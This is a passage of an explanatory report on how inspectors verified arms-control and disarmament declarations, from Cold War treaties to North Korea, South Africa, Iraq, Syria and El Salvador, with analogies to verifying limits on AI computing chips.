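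None of this was illegal, and some of it carried out withdrawals that Mikhail Gorbachev had announced in 1988 to wide approval. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) concluded that the Soviet military had also wanted to avoid the destruction requirement. US officials had predicted that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 items, but the final figure was about 23,000. The committee declined to assign blame and thought the only practical remedy would have been to finish the negotiations sooner.

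The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. Each country had to accept visits in proportion to its "objects of verification", meaning units and depots that held equipment limited by the treaty. A second inspection history on the Federation of American Scientists' website reports that the number of Soviet objects fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. During the baseline period the quota was 20% of objects, so 1,500 objects would have meant 300 visits. The Senate committee, assuming about 900 objects, expected 180.

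That was still plenty for finding large violations at declared sites. The committee cited experts who thought that about 7 inspections would give a 75% chance of detecting a 20% excess over the declared numbers, and about 11 would give a 90% chance. But the committee conceded that inspectors might never detect very small violations with certainty, because armies keep moving their equipment and a commander can always say that a few extra tanks are there temporarily for an exercise.

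The reassignments were smaller than the transfers, but they nearly made the treaty fail. The Soviet High Command had put three army divisions under the naval infantry and created a new coastal defence force, and it argued that the treaty didn't cover naval units. It also left out 1,701 armoured vehicles belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces. This removed 5,457 items from the count, although the equipment was still in Europe and only its classification had changed. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet position, and the American negotiator James Woolsey told the Soviet defence minister that Washington would accept it "over my dead body".

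The United States had also suspected omissions. US officials first told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items short. By January 1991 intelligence analysts had cut that estimate to 2,000 or 3,000, according to the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet figures for tanks, at least, nearly balanced. Subtracting the 16,400 tanks moved east and the roughly 4,000 that Soviet diplomats said the army had destroyed, exported or converted from the July 1988 total of 41,580 leaves about 21,200. The Soviet Union eventually counted 21,658, and newly built tanks could explain the difference. But all these numbers came from Moscow, so the calculation shows only that the Soviet figures were consistent with one another.

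The Americans could make an outside check with "national technical means", the satellites, radars, listening antennas and other equipment that a country operates itself without needing anyone's consent. These had limits even with objects as large as tanks. According to the committee's report, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, US intelligence found it hard in the autumn of 1990 to establish when individual items had left the zone. Analysts were reasonably confident of about 800 undeclared pieces of ground equipment. Roughly 3,000 more had reached the far side of the Urals after the signing, but nobody could prove where they had been on the day the treaty was signed. Some observers put the undeclared total as high as 18,000, and the committee concluded that no one would ever be able to confirm it.

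This was partly because the declarations described holdings on 19 November 1990, but inspectors couldn't begin work until the treaty took effect on 17 July 1992. By then, 20 months of withdrawals and scrapping had changed the equipment left to count. Intelligence was also awkward to use as evidence, since pressing a charge could mean showing allies how the United States knew. The committee responded by attaching a condition to ratification. If the President found that a country had held more than it declared, the United States would have to seek extra reductions, so that no country gained from a low declaration.

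The signatories settled the naval dispute in Vienna on 14 June 1991 without either side giving up its reading of the treaty. An official American document, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments of the Union*, goes through the terms:

- The naval and coastal units kept their 3,738 items, but the items counted against the Soviet limits, and Moscow had to remove the same number on top of its existing obligations.
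- Half of the extra tanks and artillery had to go inside the treaty zone, and Moscow could withdraw the other half if it destroyed an equal number further east.
- The rocket forces kept their 1,701 vehicles outside the limits, with a promise not to add more.
- Inspectors could reach the naval units only through challenge inspections, which a host could refuse if it gave a reasonable assurance that it had nothing to hide.

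The American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks is 466.5. The Soviet negotiators thought it absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

Equipment already beyond the Urals was subject to looser rules. Moscow pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 items there, including 6,000 tanks, by the end of 1995, and to leave "sufficient visible evidence" that it had done so. For these reductions, the diplomats understood the phrase to mean evidence visible to satellites, with no right to inspect on the ground. Russia missed the deadline, citing the cost, and one of its generals said the weather had ruined the equipment anyway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' inspection history, Russia promised in 1996 to display the weathered tanks with their hatches and engine covers open and to let foreign experts examine them at their own expense. The Arms Control Association's *Russia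 Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia finished eliminating the tanks in June 2003, twelve years after the pledge, and that NATO confirmed it.

### Numbered missiles and visits at short notice

The strategic arms treaties covered long-range nuclear weapons that both countries meant to keep, so inspectors had to know whether a missile they found was one of the permitted ones. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to replace the START treaty of 1991, every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number that stayed with it for life. Each country notified the other when it moved, converted or eliminated one of these weapons.

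The identifiers and notifications mattered most during short-notice inspections. The base commander gave the inspector a list of what was there that day, and the inspector checked the numbers on a few items against it. Without the numbers, a host could show the same missile at two bases or swap an old one for a new one. A single missile whose number was on nobody's list would also be evidence of a hidden stock, so inspectors had a limited way to check whether the inventory was complete, but they had to come across such a missile first.

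Each treaty had rules for how many warheads to count for each missile or bomber. START assigned a set number to every missile of a given type, regardless of how many it carried. New START counted the warheads on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes that it was the first treaty to let inspectors check that number directly on a missile. New START kept a fixed count for bombers, one warhead each, though a bomber can carry many. Fixed counts are easy to apply but less accurate.

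Both countries announced that they had met the limits by 5 February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The United States did so partly by disabling some of its submarине launch tubes and removing the nuclear equipment from some of its B-52 bombers. Russia complained that it couldn't confirm that these changes were irreversible, while the United States maintained that it had followed the treaty. No such dispute arose over SS-20 missiles that had been cut in two, but converted weapons survive, so the verifier has to judge how hard they would be to restore.

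New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. According to the non-profit NTI, Russia promised to stay within the central limits but stopped taking part in verification, and the United States responded with countermeasures. From then on, each side relied on the other's promise and its own satellites, without inspections or notifications.

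The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, again without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Trump called for a new treaty instead. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) said there were no active negotiations, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. As of March 2026, no legally binding limit had replaced the treaty.

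### Applying the procedures to 200,000 chips

Like the parties to the INF treaty, the developer in the example could begin with an inventory, listing all 500,000 H100-equivalents by site, rack and serial number. At 40 to a rack, they would fill 12,500 racks. A team that opened about 210 racks a day would finish in 60 days, within the treaty's window for baseline inspections. The team would find the 80,000 failed or undelivered units that a developer might use to pad its figures.

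Whether a developer gains by overstating or understating its baseline depends on how the promise is worded. A developer that promises to switch off 200,000 H100-equivalents gains by padding its list, while one that promises to come down to 300,000 gains by starting low, as the Soviet Union did in 1990. If the second developer had 500,000 and transferred 100,000 to a friendly company before the count, it could declare 400,000 and switch off only 100,000 instead of 200,000, even though every rack on its list was genuine. The negotiators could guard against this by choosing a baseline date before the talks began and reconstructing the stock from purchase records. They could also adopt the Senate committee's rule and demand extra reductions for anything that turns up later. Inspectors should arrive within weeks of the baseline date, not 20 months later.

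Serial numbers could serve the same purpose as New START's identifiers if they were hard to remove or copy. A running board that an inspector couldn't find on the list would be a violation, and a chip registry that recorded each sale could show who had bought it. Notifications would cover repairs, sales and moves between sites. The counting rule would be the H100-equivalent, which gives up accuracy for convenience, as New START does when it counts each bomber as one warhead.

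Witnessed elimination would work if the developer agreed to crush its chips, although 200,000 chips is about 74 times the number of missiles that INF inspectors dealt with. But the developer promised only to switch them off. It can switch them back on, just as an owner can restore a converted submarine tube or bring back a tank parked beyond the Urals. A partial remedy is to do what the Soviet Union promised in its 1991 statement, which was to store tanks, armoured vehicles and guns separately so that nobody could quickly assemble them into units. A developer could take the boards out of the racks and keep them in a different building from the cooling and network equipment. Inspectors could then close out the empty halls and return at short notice to check that they were still empty.

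Under a similar treaty for AI, inspectors would monitor the plants that make AI chips, as they monitored the missile plant at Votkinsk under the INF treaty. They would face a difficulty that the INF treaty avoided, because a third company owns the plant and legal chips would keep leaving it every day. When the United States proposed similar monitoring at tank and aircraft factories for the CFE treaty, its allies refused because they feared that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and put their arms exporters at a disadvantage. Satellites could find a new data centre but would be little help in tracking chips, since they had trouble with tanks in 1990 and a chip board is small enough to fit in a suitcase.

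These procedures all concern the 200,000 chips that are supposed to be off, and the verifier can adapt each one with existing tools. The neutron measurement let inspectors tell a permitted missile from a banned one without opening the canister, using an instrument that both governments had accepted in advance. No equivalent exists yet for AI chips. The 300,000 H100-equivalents still running pose the same problem as the SS-25 did, because training and inference look alike from outside. Engineers have prototypes that check what chips are doing, but no two governments have yet accepted one for inspecting each other.

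## Disputed weapons declarations in North Korea, South Africa, Iraq and Syria

Inspectors under the INF treaty had an inventory of the missiles from the start and watched crews destroy them. In North Korea, South Africa, Iraq and Syria, inspectors came later. South Africa and Iraq had already destroyed weapons with no outsider present, so inspectors had to work out what had happened from dust, waste, ledgers and people's memories. North Korea and Syria submitted incomplete declarations. South Africa and Iraq were mostly telling the truth by the end, but inspectors could confirm this only in South Africa.

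### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons, but it didn't give the IAEA a list of its nuclear material until 4 May 1992. Its officials said a plant at Yongbyon, which they called the Radiochemical Laboratory, had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in the spring of 1990. The fuel was a batch of damaged rods from a small reactor nearby. The rods reportedly contained about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the plant recovered about 90 (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*), far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

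To separate plutonium, operators dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. One such run is called a campaign. IAEA inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle freshly purified plutonium. The North Koreans had chosen which plutonium to present, but the cabinets could still contain dust from other batches.

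The dust can be dated because a reactor makes several isotopes of plutonium, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241, and half of it is gone after about 14.3 years. A campaign removes the americium along with everything else that isn't plutonium, so the purified plutonium starts with almost none, and new americium then builds up at a steady, predictable rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since separation is roughly

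t = 20.6 × ln(1 + R) years

where 20.6 is 14.3 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. (The formula ignores the much slower decay of the americium itself.) In the middle of 1992, plutonium from a campaign in the spring of 1990 should have had about 12 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241. Plutonium from a campaign a year earlier should have had about 17, and from a campaign a year later about 6. Laboratories can easily measure differences of that size. Albright reports that the IAEA's analyses of the glove-box dust pointed to distinct campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

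The method works less well on old material. *Improved Plutonium and Americium Photon Branching Ratios from Microcalorimeter Gamma Spectroscopy* (2020) tested it on reference samples about 50 years after their documented separation dates. In the best result, the method dated a sample separated on 30 September 1970 to 22 October of that year. Another sample came out a year too old with the standard nuclear data and six months too old with better data. But a 1% error in R shifts the date by about two months in a 50-year-old sample and by only about a week in a two-year-old one, so errors in the data can't explain campaigns a year apart.

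The dates still didn't prove that North Korea had processed extra fuel, because purifying the same plutonium a second time would also have produced a later date. The inspectors therefore compared the mixture of plutonium isotopes in different samples. Chemical separation doesn't change that mixture, so plutonium and its waste should match if they came from the same rods. The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared plutonium, which implied that other rods had gone through the plant. The inspectors also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed and would therefore have contained more plutonium.

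North Korea replied that waste from a small 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It provided few operating records to support these explanations. Some American and IAEA officials thought they could account for a few of the mismatches, but not for the glove-box measurements.

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. If the extra fuel came from a research reactor, North Korea had hidden at most a few tens of grams of plutonium. If it came from the Yongbyon reactor, North Korea could have hidden several kilograms. That reactor had stopped for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload at least half its core. Albright estimated that the unloaded fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

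The waste could have settled the dispute, because its volume and composition depend on how much fuel the plant has processed. Satellite photographs showed two likely waste sites that had been camouflaged shortly before inspections began. One was a two-storey building near the plant, with trenches that suggested connecting pipes. In later photographs, earth covered the lower storey. When inspectors visited in September 1992, they saw what looked like a one-storey military building and had no equipment that could detect a basement.

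North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the sites were military and objecting that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts first. In April 1993 its governing board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion of plutonium to weapons, but it did not claim that North Korea had diverted any.

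A last opportunity came in spring 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. The agency wanted a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, to check whether they had been there since 1986 or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea unloaded the rods much faster than expected, using a machine that Western intelligence hadn't known about, and offered to let inspectors take samples from the storage pond afterwards. By then nobody could tell which position each rod had come from, and the agency said measurements would be meaningless.

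How much reactor fuel North Korea unloaded in 1989 is still unresolved. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, estimated that the country had about 40 kilograms of plutonium in 2020 if it unloaded nothing in 1989, and about 46 kilograms if it unloaded the whole core. Each estimate is uncertain by at least 8 kilograms, so the disputed 6 kilograms or so is too small to detect in an estimate of the total.

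### Measuring a reactor's past

While North Korea and the agency were arguing about records and fuel rods, the physicist Steve Fetter suggested examining the reactor itself. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) gave that name to the practice of estimating past production from physical traces. Fetter reasoned that people who know a plant well can invent a consistent set of false records. Ink and fibres might expose a forged paper document, but he warned that operators could alter computer files easily and without detection.

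In a reactor like the one at Yongbyon, graphite blocks surround the fuel and slow down the neutrons. Fuel comes and goes, but the graphite stays for the life of the reactor. It contains small impurities such as calcium. When an atom of calcium-40 absorbs a neutron it becomes calcium-41, which hardly exists in nature and has a half-life of 103,000 years. The share of calcium that has changed is roughly

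σ × Φ

where σ is the chance of absorption, expressed as an area, and Φ is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. For calcium-40, σ is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. After one production cycle, with a fluence of about 10²⁰, about 41 calcium atoms in a million have changed. After decades of use, with a fluence of 10²², the number is about 4,100. Since the same neutrons turn uranium into plutonium, the calcium gives an estimate of how much plutonium the reactor has made.

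Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10%. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States improved on that by measuring the ratio between two isotopes of the same element, so they did not need to know how much of the impurity was there at the start. They tested the method at full scale on a British power reactor at Trawsfynydd. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) reports standard errors below 2% for well-characterised graphite reactors. The work is laborious because it takes several hundred samples from across the core, according to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013).

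De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that the Yongbyon reactor made 77 kilograms of plutonium up to 2020 if North Korea replaced no fuel in 1989. An error of 10% would be 7.7 kilograms, just under the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, while an error of 2% would be 1.5 kilograms. But inspectors need to drill into the graphite before anyone dismantles the reactor, and North Korea hasn't let them do so.

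The method also can't show, even with better measurements, whether a reactor operator used spare neutrons to make plutonium or tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts nuclear weapons. The graphite records only the total number of neutrons. Fetter concluded that an inspector could check only whether the declared amounts of both products were consistent with that total.

Uranium production is harder to verify. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a much larger waste stream, called tails, with less. Fetter proposed testing the tails for a rarer isotope, uranium-234. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12% higher if the plant made bomb-grade uranium than if it made ordinary reactor fuel. But the uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10%, so the inspector needs to know where the ore came from. A cheater could also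 hide the tails.

Fetter thought hiding tails would be a large job for a big producer, because concealing a tenth of American production of highly enriched uranium would mean hiding 100,000 tons of them. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) calls hiding them "trivially easy" and proposes measuring radiation damage in a plastic inside the enrichment equipment instead. A small programme would have far fewer containers to hide, so checking tails is least reliable where a few bombs' worth of material matters most. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2014 that researchers had achieved little on uranium, and in South Africa the IAEA had to rely mainly on written records.

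### South Africa opens its ledgers

South Africa made highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant at Pelindaba from 1978 to 1989 and used it to build six bombs and part of a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme's engineers to dismantle the bombs. By 6 September 1991 they had melted down all the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. South Africa concluded its safeguards agreement with the IAEA ten days later. Its initial report listed its nuclear material, but the government did not disclose that it had built bombs.

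The agency therefore began checking the uranium from a weapons programme without official confirmation that the programme had existed. Its team calculated how much uranium-235 had entered the pilot plant and how much had come out in the product and the tails. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the two amounts didn't match. The team suspected poor bookkeeping. The plant's managers had carefully measured the valuable enriched uranium but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the tails, which they considered nearly worthless.

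By Fetter's figures, making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 1,000 kilograms of tails. If the tails are recorded as 0.2% uranium-235 but actually contain 0.22%, they hold 2.2 kilograms of it instead of 2. The 0.2-kilogram difference is about 4% of the uranium-235 in the weapons-grade product. If a small error like this in measuring waste is repeated over a decade, inspectors could mistake it for enough missing uranium to make a bomb.

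The team then looked for evidence that would have been hard to forge consistently. It compared the declared output with records of electricity use, of which parts of the plant had been running, and of material going in and coming out. These records agreed with each other and with the declaration. The agency's rules required the plant to keep records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s. The inspectors also analysed the uranium itself and took environmental samples. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of missing material.

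The agency had also visited a site prepared for nuclear tests without recognising it. Acting on information it had received, its team went to an air force range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert and saw a metal building on a concrete floor, which the hosts described as a store and workshop. The agency found no evidence of nuclear testing, and there had been no test, but South Africa had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s. Even a correct inventory of the country's uranium didn't show what the country had done with it.

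De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. IAEA inspectors then returned, this time with weapons experts, and interviewed the people who had run it. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) describes how they rebuilt the programme's history from these interviews, official documents and programme records. They could follow the bomb uranium through two sets of accounts, because Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons, had received it from the Atomic Energy Corporation and later sent it back. They also matched the serial numbers on surviving components with the log books in which engineers had recorded how they built each bomb.

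For the pilot plant, the team reviewed thousands of operating records, focusing on shutdowns and on chemical losses specific to the plant's design, which led to a "substantial reduction" in the gap. In its account of the balance, the agency gave no figure for the remaining gap, but it concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. It postponed resolving a gap at a second, larger plant because that plant was designed to make only reactor fuel. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled its bombs.

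By the day before De Klerk's speech, South African officials had destroyed most of the classified documents. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, or of how workers had taken apart the first bomb. The inspectors advised the government to destroy the remaining sensitive items, because surviving drawings and parts could help someone else build a weapon, and to keep the archive for three months in case of further questions. Inspectors could still check the government's production accounts after it destroyed the designs, because these were separate records.

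South Africa's cooperation made the result credible, but a cooperative host can still conceal something, as South Africa had done in 1992. The cooperation counted for more because the agency chose much of what to examine. The team asked for old records beyond those first offered, added sites to the government's list, and returned with new questions when the numbers didn't match. Each request could have exposed a false account. North Korea had also invited the inspectors to visit any site, but withdrew the invitation when they asked to see under the floor.

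### Iraq cannot prove the truth

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to give them up under international supervision. Iraq handed over part of its stock, but that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest and did not keep records that could later satisfy inspectors. Until 1995, it also denied that it had ever produced biological weapons.

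UN inspectors spent most of the 1990s trying to reconstruct the missing part. According to the Arms Control Association, they supervised the destruction of large quantities of weapons but left many questions for their successors, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which began inspections in November 2002. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had a database of about a million entries. Its 173-page *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) groups about 100 open issues into 29 clusters.

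Anthrax was among the most serious disputes over Iraq's declarations. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it in 1991. The inspectors thought it could have made considerably more and presumed that about 10,000 litres might still exist. They had no reliable figure for the amount made or the amount destroyed, and they needed both to work out how much remained.

Iraq tried to produce evidence. Its workers dug up the remains of bombs, and UN News (2003) reported that a UN team examined the munitions and fragments and surveyed the site from the air. *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (UN News, 2003) reported that Iraqi officials said in early March they would soon propose a way to measure how much anthrax and VX, a nerve agent, they had disposed of. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that even a good measurement of the anthrax in the ground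 would leave room for interpretation. The inspectors would still need to know how much Iraq had made, since finding residue from 8,500 litres would not rule out the existence of another 10,000.

Blix also wanted to interview people who had taken part in the destruction, and Iraq had supplied many names in the month before his speech. In the speech, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, he asked above all for "credible accounts", or for the weapons themselves if they existed. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks after the speech.

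The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, published its main report in the autumn of 2004. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed, though it did find a small number of old chemical shells. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but the group couldn't document that the destruction was complete, even though its staff could go anywhere and question captured officials.

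Iraq really had reduced its banned weapons, but most of the evidence was lost in 1991. Its later behaviour made the reduction even harder to verify. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, so full openness had a drawback for him even though he had little to hide. Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can expose a weakness therefore applies to Iraq, even though it had largely disarmed.

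Gaps in the accounts were weak evidence of hidden weapons. Even governments that have counted carefully can't account for all their own material, and nobody takes their gaps as proof of a secret arsenal. Wood and colleagues report that the United States has a gap of 2.4 tonnes in its plutonium accounts, enough for 300 bombs by the IAEA's measure. A British audit found a gap of 0.29 tonnes, which the government put down to poor or missing records and old measuring equipment.

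Missing records were weak evidence that Iraq had kept weapons, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an official at the start of 2003 thought Iraq was equally likely to have kept some anthrax or destroyed it all. Suppose also that a government that had kept some would fail to produce good records 95% of the time, and one that had destroyed everything in haste would fail 80% of the time. The missing records would then raise the probability of hidden anthrax from 50% to 54%. If inspectors then searched, with a 60% chance of finding any hidden stock, and found nothing, the probability would fall to 32%. In February 2003, Blix warned the Security Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, although he couldn't rule it out. Officials who began almost certain that Iraq was lying would have stayed nearly as certain, because neither the missing records nor the searches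 were strong enough evidence to overturn that belief.

### Syria's repeated corrections

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, verified that contractors and governments had destroyed all of it by January 2016. Inspectors had followed the destruction from the start, unlike in Iraq, but the destruction covered only what Syria had declared.

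In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. The team interviewed Syrian officials, requested documents and took samples at sites connected with the programme. Syria amended its declaration at least 17 times. In 2020 the OPCW concluded that Syria had produced nerve agents, or filled weapons with them, at a plant it had declared as never used for chemical weapons. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. International investigators had also found that Syrian forces used sarin in 2017, three years after the last declared chemicals left the country.

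An amendment can be an honest correction, and inspectors should want a government to make one when it finds a mistake in its declaration. Corrections are some reason to trust a government's records if it regularly reports its own omissions, but they are a reason to expect more omissions if it changes its account only after inspectors bring back a sample that contradicts it.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. The organisation estimated that more than 100 locations might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared. The new government has little reason to defend his declaration, but it has to find documents and staff scattered by the war.

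### What past AI computing leaves behind

Fetter looked for isotopes that lasted, stayed where they formed, and could have come only from the reactor. AI computing leaves traces too, but none meets all three conditions as well as calcium-41 in graphite does.

Electricity use, like neutron fluence, measures total activity. Suppose each H100-equivalent in the running example draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the cooling. The run that trained the newest model, with 250,000 chips for 120 days, would have used about 1 terawatt-hour. The power company would have a record of this that the developer couldn't edit. Old bills could also expose the inflated baseline. A developer with 500,000 busy chips would have drawn 700 megawatts, but if only 420,000 worked, it would have drawn at most 588 megawatts, which is 16% less.

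The developer could answer that the other 80,000 chips had been idle, and an electricity bill wouldn't show whether that was true. Nor would it show whether the chips were used for training or inference, just as a reactor's graphite can't show whether the reactor made plutonium or tritium. If a verifier could estimate computing from electricity to within 10%, Fetter's original figure for plutonium, the error on 300,000 running chips could be up to 30,000 chips. The undeclared hall abroad has its own meter, and the verifier won't know to ask for its readings.

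Purchase orders help establish the opening stock, the figure Blix lacked. A seller's invoices could show how many chips the developer had ever received, and an auditor could compare that total with the chips in the racks and those scrapped. The developer would need the seller's help to falsify both companies' records. The total would still omit chips sold to a subsidiary or a friendly company unless the seller disclosed those invoices too.

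Hardware wear is the closest equivalent to Fetter's graphite. Chips age slightly with use, and storage drives record how much data has been written to them. In principle, a verifier could examine a sample and estimate how heavily the machines had been used. But heat and voltage also affect ageing, a developer can replace worn parts, and a chip used for a year to answer customers' questions may look much like one used to train models. Before anyone relied on such a test, engineers would need to try it on equipment whose history they already knew, as the Pacific Northwest researchers did at Trawsfynydd.

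Backups could contradict an AI developer's declaration, much as the dust in the glove boxes contradicted North Korea's. A developer that claims to have trained only one large model may have cleaned up its main storage but forgotten an old copy that contains logs or half-finished versions of two others. File dates are weaker evidence than americium, which builds up at a fixed rate, because an engineer can alter them. Fetter's warning about computer records applies to almost everything an AI developer keeps. A copy that an outside company received at the time is much better evidence than one that the developer produces later.

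The same traces would help an honest developer. If it erases a model and its records together, it might be unable to prove what it destroyed, as Iraq was. It could instead keep the accounts separate from the designs, as South Africa did, by saving invoices, power readings and job logs when it deletes the weights. South Africa could answer the inspectors' questions only because its plant managers had kept more records than the rules required, so an agreement would have to require this record-keeping before the drawdown starts and for longer than five years.

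## How peacekeepers counted weapons and fighters that armed groups reported

When a civil war ends in a negotiated peace, the UN or another outside body often has to oversee the disarmament of an armed group, and it usually starts from a list that the group wrote. Guerrilla armies rarely keep records as good as South Africa's, and a group that has survived by hiding its weapons has good reasons not to publish a count of them.

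Peacekeepers are in a weaker position than treaty inspectors. Under the INF treaty, both governments had satellites, an exchanged inventory and the right to return at short notice. Peacekeepers mostly go where the armed group lets them, and they seldom have a reliable earlier count to compare with the group's list. The group may also have a reason to misreport its numbers, because they can determine whether it receives money, army posts or the right to stand for election.

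### El Salvador's second inventory

The FMLN, an alliance of five guerrilla groups, made peace with El Salvador's government in January 1992. Its fighters gathered in 15 agreed areas and put their weapons, apart from personal rifles, in locked stores. Each store needed two keys, one held by a UN observer and the other by the local FMLN commander. The observers checked the weapons against an inventory from the FMLN's leaders. *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that senior observers knew this inventory left weapons out but accepted it in good faith because the whole agreement depended on trust.

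On 15 December 1992 the mission certified that the FMLN had handed over and destroyed everything on the list. The FMLN needed that certification to become a legal political party.

On 23 May 1993 a hidden weapons store blew up in a car repair shop in Managua, Nicaragua. One of the FMLN's five groups denied owning the store, then admitted it and disclosed others. Five houses in Managua held 1,240 rifles, 19 surface-to-air missiles and 1.4 million rounds of ammunition. The FMLN eventually disclosed 114 caches in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras, according to the study. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons* puts the number at 120.

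The study's item counts show how much the FMLN had kept back.

| Items the UN saw destroyed | Before the explosion | After it | Share that came after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual and support weapons | 7,505 | 2,725 | 27% |
| Surface-to-air missiles | 54 | 20 | 27% |
| Grenades | 2,388 | 6,840 | 74% |
| Rockets | 32 | 108 | 77% |
| Explosives (kg) | 687 | 4,420 | 87% |
| Rounds of ammunition | 382,971 | 3,649,635 | 91% |

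The head of the UN mission said the FMLN had surrendered about 70% of its weapons by the December deadline. It had surrendered 61% of its individual and support weapons by then, and 73% by the day of the explosion, according to the study's figures. But it still had nine-tenths of its ammunition, so judging by surrendered rifles alone would have underestimated its remaining strength.

Comparing weapons with fighters wouldn't have exposed the shortfall. The UN gave demobilisation certificates to 8,430 people. The weapons destroyed before the explosion amounted to 0.9 per person, which looks plausible for a guerrilla army, and the final total was 1.2 per person. In Colombia in 2017, a UN mission collected 8,994 weapons from the FARC guerrillas, more than one for each fighter in the camps. The mission also emptied hidden stores in the countryside, but it depended on the FARC to disclose their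 locations. The ratio also depends on who counts as a fighter, because including part-time members who never enter a camp would lower it.

The mission in El Salvador had a better figure than the FMLN's first list. Its chief military observer said that the second inventory was close to his own original estimate of the group's weapons. But the mission based its December certificate on the first list. Observers who later answered a questionnaire for the study believed they had missed no opportunity to disarm anyone, but agreed that they did not really know how many weapons the FMLN still had.

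The leader of the group that owned the Managua store wrote to the UN Secretary-General that his group distrusted the army and had hidden the weapons as "a last bargaining chip" to make sure the government carried out its side of the agreement (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1993). He added that the group had meant to give up the weapons but hadn't got around to it.

The penalty was light. According to UN Peacekeeping's history of the mission, the Security Council agreed that suspending the FMLN as a party could severely damage the peace process. The UN certified the disarmament a second time in August 1993, and the following March the FMLN won 21 of the 84 seats in parliament. The FMLN did lose credibility, which its leaders had expected to be damaging. But if punishing a violation would do the other side too much harm, then by the earlier calculation about penalties, only a very high chance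 of detection will deter one. After the second list, the head of the mission said only that he was "hopeful" that it was complete.

### More soldiers on paper than in the field

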